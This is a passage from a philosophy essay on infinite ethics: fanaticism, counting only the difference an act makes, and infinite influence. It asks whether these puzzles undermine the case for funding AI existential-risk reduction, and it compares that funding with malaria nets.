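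Askell's cycle already counts against rules of this kind. Bostrom's own worry is about step 1, which gives infinite value absolute priority. If an act makes infinite good more likely by less than a trillionth of one percent, with no offsetting risk of infinite bad, the agent must choose it even if the act is certain to destroy a million human species. This is fanaticism, and it could arise outside thought experiments. An agent who followed the rule might spend their life speculating about which gods could exist and what would please them.

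Defenders can answer that the strange possibilities cancel out. For every imaginable god who rewards cruelty with infinite bliss, there is another who punishes it with infinite torment. We have no idea which is more likely, so Step 1 would always end in a tie.

Bostrom doubts this because the cancellation would have to be exact. Our credences about such matters depend on how simple a hypothesis seems, loose analogies, what authorities have said, and hunches. It would be "almost miraculous" if all of these balanced exactly. If they don't, the problem is worse than before, because a hunch now outweighs every finite consideration.

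He is more hopeful about a different defense. Perhaps one infinite possibility is much more likely than the others and happens to give us reason to behave decently. For example, our descendants might discover physics that lets them create infinitely many people, and a society that ends hunger is probably more likely to survive and use that power well than one that commits genocide. The rule would then recommend fairly normal behavior, but for an odd reason. Genocide would ultimately be wrong because it reduces the chance of an infinitely good future. Without some such connection, its wrongness would depend on a small remaining chance that the world is finite.

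### Count only the difference an act makes

All the repairs so far keep the assumption that an agent should evaluate the whole world. Bostrom's "causal approach" drops this assumption and counts only the changes an act brings about. He imagines an endless line of people who are alternately happy (1) and unhappy (−1). Suppose you can raise one happy person from 1 to 2. The total is undefined whether you do it or not, but the change is +1, so on this approach you should do it.

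Sandberg and Manheim reason similarly. Bostrom thinks the approach fits poorly with aggregative consequentialism, because it obliges you to do good even when you are certain that the total value of the world won't change.

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, offer a way around this objection. Their subject is longtermism, the view that the moral value of present acts depends mainly on their effects on the far future, but their method is general. They compare two worlds at each "location", which may be a person or a point in space and time, and then add up the differences. If the sum is positive in whatever order we add the terms, the first world is better. They illustrate this principle, Sum of Differences, with two worlds that are the same from the fourth location onward:

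| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 | All later locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second world | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so the first world is better. The agent takes the rest of the world into account, but it makes no difference to the ranking. The good act therefore makes the world better, even though it doesn't change the cardinal total. According to Tarsney and Wilkinson, almost every serious proposal for extending additive theories to infinite worlds implies this principle, and they know of only three exceptions.

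They then extend it to choices under uncertainty. For each location, the agent compares the probability of each level of value under the two acts. If the probabilities are the same, the agent ignores the location, even if the act might change what happens there. The agent can therefore ignore the Boltzmann brains of the distant future. What we do today may affect which of them appear, but nobody can say that donating to charity makes a happy one more likely than an unhappy one.

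This is the most successful of the four repairs. It doesn't need the original premise that the world is probably finite, provided that our acts have *predictable* effects on only finitely many locations. The physical limits Sandberg and Manheim describe are good but not conclusive evidence that this condition holds.

### What if our influence is infinite?

There are several ways in which the condition could fail:

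- **New physics.** If relativity is wrong, our influence might not be limited by the speed of light. Bostrom considers stipulating that effects outside our future light cone (the region that light from here and now can reach) don't count. But if we came to think that we could help people out there, it would surely be wrong to ignore them.
- **Unusual spacetimes.** Even at light speed, our effects could reach infinitely many people if an infinite space goes through endless cycles. Eternal inflation is less clear. Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, notes that it may produce an infinite universe of which only a finite volume lies in our causal future.
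- **Future technology.** Tarsney and Wilkinson mention computers that perform infinitely many operations in a finite time, and descendants who deliberately create new universes.
- **Distant copies.** An infinite universe probably contains infinitely many people almost exactly like you, facing almost exactly the same choice.

The last of these depends on an unusual view of decisions rather than on new physics. Carlsmith asks us to imagine choosing between a family vacation and a $5,000 donation that saves a life. Donating is strong evidence that your copies donate too. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, so donating counts as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many vacations. Tarsney and Wilkinson add that some credence in such a theory may be enough, if we treat uncertainty about decision theory like any other uncertainty.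 For anyone who takes this route seriously, the size of the whole universe matters again, because the copies exist only if it is infinite or at least extremely large. Sandberg and Manheim reply that people defend these decision theories mainly on the ground that they lead to better consequences, so it would be "a bit perverse" to use them to undermine consequentialism.

Infinite influence doesn't always prevent comparison. If an act raises the chance that an infinite population of happy people will exist from 50% to 51%, every difference it makes to expected value is positive, and Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle ranks it above doing nothing. If instead half of the population would be happy (1) and half miserable (−1), the act adds 0.01 in expectation at infinitely many locations and subtracts 0.01 at infinitely many others. The sum of these differences depends on the order in which they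 are added, so the principle doesn't rank the act against doing nothing.

We can handle some of these cases if we may take account of where people are. Wilkinson discusses a method that adds up the value inside a sphere around some starting point and lets the sphere grow. If one world has the higher total at every sufficiently large radius, wherever we start, the method ranks it as better. It therefore ranks a world in which two thirds of the people along an endless row are happy above one in which a third are. Bostrom objects that we could turn the second world into the first by having people swap places, without making anybody better or worse off. Wilkinson adds that, according to relativity, distances in time depend on how fast the observer is moving, so the simple method's verdicts do too. He shows how to modify the method to avoid this problem, but Bostrom's objection remains.

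Manheim and Carlsmith have argued online about whether any of this deserves attention. Manheim complained that Carlsmith's essay spent more effort on a topic with little bearing on real decisions, since even theories with an infinite universe suggest that we can affect only a finite part of it. Carlsmith answered that he had granted this in the essay. His case rested on the remaining chance that physics is wrong and on the possibility of influence through copies. He also thought that an ethical theory should cover impossible cases, because we have clear intuitions about some of them. For example, we think an infinite heaven is better than an infinite hell.

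Manheim replied that people with limited time need a better reason to study a possibility than a nonzero probability. He argued that ideas as entertaining as infinite ethics should face a higher standard of plausibility, because they attract attention whether or not they are true. He also distrusts intuitions about infinite heavens, which he sees as rules learned from ordinary cases and applied far outside them. This is a good argument about how to use one's time, but declining to study the problem doesn't fix the calculation for a person who maximizes expected value and finds that every option has an infinite or undefined value.

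Sandberg and Manheim's paper does address that person, questioning whether the small credence they concede to infinite value should dominate the decision. It does so only if the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its expected value. One common argument for risk neutrality is that gains and losses even out over many gambles. Someone who prefers a certain $100 to a 60% chance of $200 has reason to switch if the offer will come up every week. But the gamble on infinite value depends on the laws of physics, which are fixed, so it can't be repeated.

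They are right that this argument for risk neutrality fails here, but ordinary caution about risk does not solve the problem. If an agent gives a one-in-a-trillion chance a tenth of its normal weight, an infinite gain multiplied by that weight is still infinite. The agent has to ignore the chance altogether or put an upper bound on how much any outcome can count. Ignoring the chance brings back Barrington's objections. Kosonen shows that bounded theories, combined with an additive view of value, sometimes recommend a gamble that is better for no one and worse for some.

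The finitist's best option is probably to count only the difference an act makes and ignore the possibility that this difference is infinite. Bostrom mentions this combination and considers it ad hoc, but agrees that it distorts decisions less than infinity shades alone. The research council can now take the Oxford theory seriously, because funding it wouldn't affect infinitely many lives even if the theory were true. The council would go wrong only on proposals like one to find out whether people could create new universes, because it would have to ignore the outcomes that make the question important.

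## What does this change about the priority of AI risk?

Longtermists often argue for work on AI safety by multiplying a small cut in risk by the number of people who might live in the future. If the expected value of the future is undefined, this multiplication is meaningless. Vaden Masrani (2020) makes this objection in a blog post, and one reply was that the universe we can reach is finite.

### Masrani's objection

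Masrani criticizes an example from *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent) by 0.001%, and that smaller grants would have a proportionate effect. A $10,000 donation would then lower the probability by 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If 10¹⁵ people are still to come, that would save 100,000 lives in expectation. The same money would save about three lives if given to the Against Malaria Foundation, at about $3,500 a life.

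Masrani answers that the expected size of the future is undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures. In one of them somebody shouts "1", in another "2", and so on. He compares them to an endless row of alternating white and black balls. Half the balls seem to be black, but if we rearrange the row so that two black balls follow each white one, two thirds seem to be black. He concludes that the probability of drawing a black ball is meaningless, and so is the probability of a future in which humanity has died out.

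Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *A case against strong longtermism*, Owen replied that the problem would disappear if we were certain that the accessible universe was finite and had some finite time limit. He is right, because such a universe has room for at most some number M of people, so the expected number of people must lie between zero and M whatever probabilities we give to the possible futures. An expected value can be finite even when there are infinitely many possibilities. If you toss a fair coin until it lands tails, you might need any number of tosses, but the expected number is two.

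Owen's reply needs certainty, though, and "probably finite" doesn't provide it. Masrani makes this point in *A response to the EA forum* with the Pasadena game, a puzzle from decision theory. A coin is tossed until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The probability of this is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + .... Added in that order, the terms sum to about 0.69, but reordering them can produce any total. Someone who assigns any nonzero probability to playing this game after ordering a pizza therefore can't calculate the expected value of ordering the pizza.

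Every prize in the game is finite, so the calculation could still fail if we were certain that the world is finite but had no upper limit on how big it might be.

So the finitist has no full answer to Masrani, but Masrani's objection does less harm to the case for AI safety than he intends. As Owen says, if a small credence in unbounded value ruins the calculation for an AI grant, it also ruins the one for malaria nets, because saving a child affects the future too. Masrani's remaining reason to prefer the nets is that their figures come from careful measurement, while Greaves and MacAskill made theirs up. This complaint is serious, and it applies equally whether the universe is finite or infinite.

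A commenter under the forum copy of his reply, *Proving too much* (2021), argues that we can leave out the infinite part of the future if its probabilities are the same whatever we do. This is a better answer than saying that the world is probably finite. It is close to Tarsney and Wilkinson's result, and it also requires our predictable effects to be finite. How much that requirement matters depends on whose lives are supposed to justify the priority of AI risk. The table applies the same 10⁻¹⁰ cut in risk to four answers to that question.

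| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Everyone alive now (8 billion) | 0.8 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's figure (10¹⁵) | 100,000 |
| A vast finite future (10³⁰) | 10²⁰ |
| Infinitely many | Infinite or undefined |

### People alive now

About 8 billion people are alive. Cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 of them in expectation, which is a great deal of good even if no one else is ever born.

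This argument doesn't depend on the world being finite. In an infinite world, it fails under the default theory, which adds up all the value in the cosmos, but so does the argument for pulling a child out of a pond. Anyone who can justify the rescue another way, by counting only the difference it makes or by appealing to a duty, can defend this argument the same way.

The argument is less decisive than longtermists would like. On Greaves and MacAskill's numbers, a $10,000 grant to AI safety saves 0.8 present lives, or one life per $12,500, so malaria nets do three to four times as much good per dollar. If the grants worked four times as well as they suppose, AI safety would be slightly better. Nobody knows the true figure to within a factor of four, or probably even a factor of a hundred. AI risk is therefore one strong candidate among several, and the choice between them depends on ordinary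 questions about what the money achieves.

### A vast but finite future

Now suppose that 10³⁰ people could live in the future. A 10⁻¹⁰ shift in the chance that they do is worth 10²⁰ lives, more than ten billion times the number of people alive today. Even a shift of 8 × 10⁻²⁷ would match the 8,000 lives above.

Fanaticism remains a problem for ethics even if the world is finite. Bostrom gives the example of a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe, which outweighs whatever else is at stake if the catastrophe would strike a large enough finite number of people. He still thinks infinity makes the problem worse, because with finite stakes some chances are too small to justify the sacrifice. This is an advantage for the finitist, but with 10³⁰ lives at stake it matters only at extremely low probabilities.

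This argument doesn't strictly need a finite world either, only that our predictable effects be finite or at least comparable. The greater danger to it is that people will respond to the puzzles of infinite ethics by giving up adding lives together impartially. One alternative Tarsney and Wilkinson consider is to discount value simply because it comes later. At 1% a year, a life in a thousand years would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and the discounted total could be finite even if the future were endless. Another is to count only people who will exist whatever we choose. Either would weaken the case for longtermism without affecting the argument based on people alive now. Tarsney and Wilkinson find these alternatives less plausible than extending the additive theory to infinite worlds, but concede that the difficulties with infinite worlds count somewhat in the alternatives'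 favor.

### Infinite stakes

Some people who do include infinite value in their calculations end up caring about much the same things. One example is Bostrom's idea that our descendants might use new physics to create infinitely many people, which he calls a naturalistic stabilizing assumption. We needn't think that they will probably succeed, only that some acts improve the odds more than others. Bostrom doesn't apply this to AI, but it's easy to do so, because if AI caused human extinction, we would have no descendants to try this.

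Oddly, the argument works best if the cosmos is finite, as the finitist claims. Under Bostrom's extended decision rule, the aim is a world with infinite good and at most finite bad. Our descendants might turn a finite cosmos into such a world, but they couldn't do this with a cosmos that already contains infinite amounts of both good and bad.

AI also complicates the argument because a system that wiped out humanity might go on to develop the same physics and create infinite populations of its own. We would then have to choose between two infinite futures run on different values, which are hard to rank. Tarsney and Wilkinson imagine an endless society whose members have well-being of 2, 6, 2, 6 and so on under one set of norms, and 3, 4, 3, 4 and so on under another. The average is higher under the first set, and the distribution is more equal under the second. Infinitely many people are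 better off under each set than under the other, and the principles that rank easier cases don't rank these two.

Tarsney and Wilkinson also note that such cases are likely to arise when an action makes a predictable difference to humanity's future. What you eat for breakfast probably doesn't, but work on extinction or on the values of future societies is meant to. The case for this work gets stronger if the infinite outcomes can be compared, and may collapse if they can't. But they think widespread incomparability would be a reason to reject the additive theory rather than to stop caring about the future.

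Without settling any of this, Carlsmith concludes that taking infinity seriously, for now, means helping humanity become a wiser and more technologically capable civilization, and leaving the infinite projects to our successors. He thinks we are bad at infinite ethics and will be for some time, while such a civilization would understand both the ethics and the physics much better. He would be nervous about anyone who left a job preventing pandemics to try to break out of a simulation, or who became a Catholic because Catholicism seemed slightly more likely than its rivals.

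This advice is sensible, and it supports AI safety in a broad sense because its goal is a future that is wise as well as populated. But it assumes that powerful successors would use infinite power well. They could also create infinite misery, and if we can't compare the possible results, we can't prove that keeping the option open is an improvement. Carlsmith is betting that wisdom helps, and most of us would accept that without proof.

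Jonathan Knutzen's argument in *Every History* points the other way. If space is infinite and filled with matter throughout, every finite course of events that the laws of physics allow will happen somewhere. Somewhere a near-copy of Gavrilo Princip decides not to shoot the archduke, and the First World War never starts. Knutzen adds that we can't change which histories occur or in what proportions. If your copies help a person in need two thirds of the time, your own decision determines only which kind of history you are in, and the ratio stays the same.

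The same goes for extinction. In some histories humanity died out in the Pleistocene, in others it will die out in the 22nd century, and in others it spreads through space for billions of years. All of these histories exist whatever happens to us. Knutzen therefore asks why somebody concerned only with the value of the universe as a whole should care which history is ours. He grants that principles like Tarsney and Wilkinson's may rank survival above extinction, but thinks they don't answer this question.

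The weak step in Knutzen's argument is the inference that if the pattern doesn't change, the world doesn't improve. If an AI catastrophe kills the people on this planet, they lose their lives and no copy elsewhere gains anything. By the Pareto principle, the world is worse, even though the proportions are the same. The argument has force only for someone who cares about the pattern and not about the people in it.

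Knutzen himself doesn't want to abandon humanity. He points to two philosophers whose reasons for preserving it don't depend on improving the universe. Johann Frick thinks survival is the fitting response to the value humanity has, and Samuel Scheffler appeals to our love for humanity and to the way our own projects depend on its future. A father who comforts his crying daughter has no reason to stop when he learns that she has infinitely many copies. Knutzen also allows that consequentialists could adapt by counting what happens "around here", and he doesn't regard his challenge as decisive.

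Unusually, knowing that the *whole* universe was finite would help here, since saving one civilization would then change the total. But even that might not be enough, because, as Knutzen notes, every history also seems to occur on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in different branches of reality rather than in distant regions of space.

### Is concern about AI a bet on tiny probabilities?

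Many people who work on AI don't think the chance of disaster is negligible, although critics sometimes treat worry about it as another Pascal's wager. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, and Fortune (2026) quotes his estimate of the risk as "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%, and that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who long expected a fairly gradual and safe transition, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

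These estimates are judgments, and sceptics put the risk far lower. Hubinger considers the danger from current models low. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, he worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. Some people dismissed his statement as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, though Axios points out that leading figures in the field have said similar things for years. But the risk would have to be very low for the stakes to be small. A 10% risk to 8 billion people is 800 million deaths in expectation, and a one in 10,000 risk is still 800,000.

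None of this shows what a particular person or grant can achieve. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, a billion dollars would reduce a 10% risk to 9.999%, and the $10,000 donor is responsible for a hundred-thousandth of that reduction. The critics are right that the donor's chance of making the difference is tiny, but a voter's chance of deciding an election is also tiny, and few people think that makes voting a Pascal's wager.

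Ignoring such chances would also have strange results. Suppose we disregard any chance below one in a million, and 100,000 donors who give $10,000 each would together cut the risk by one in 100,000. We would have to take their combined effect seriously while treating each donation as if it did nothing.

The donor doesn't need 10³⁰ future people to justify the gift, let alone infinitely many. On the same numbers, and leaving aside the later effects of malaria nets, the AI grant saves as many lives as the nets if about 29 billion lives are at stake. Eight billion of those people are already alive, and at roughly 130 million births a year, the rest will be born within about 160 years. The 0.001% figure, which Greaves and MacAskill invented for their example, most needs checking.
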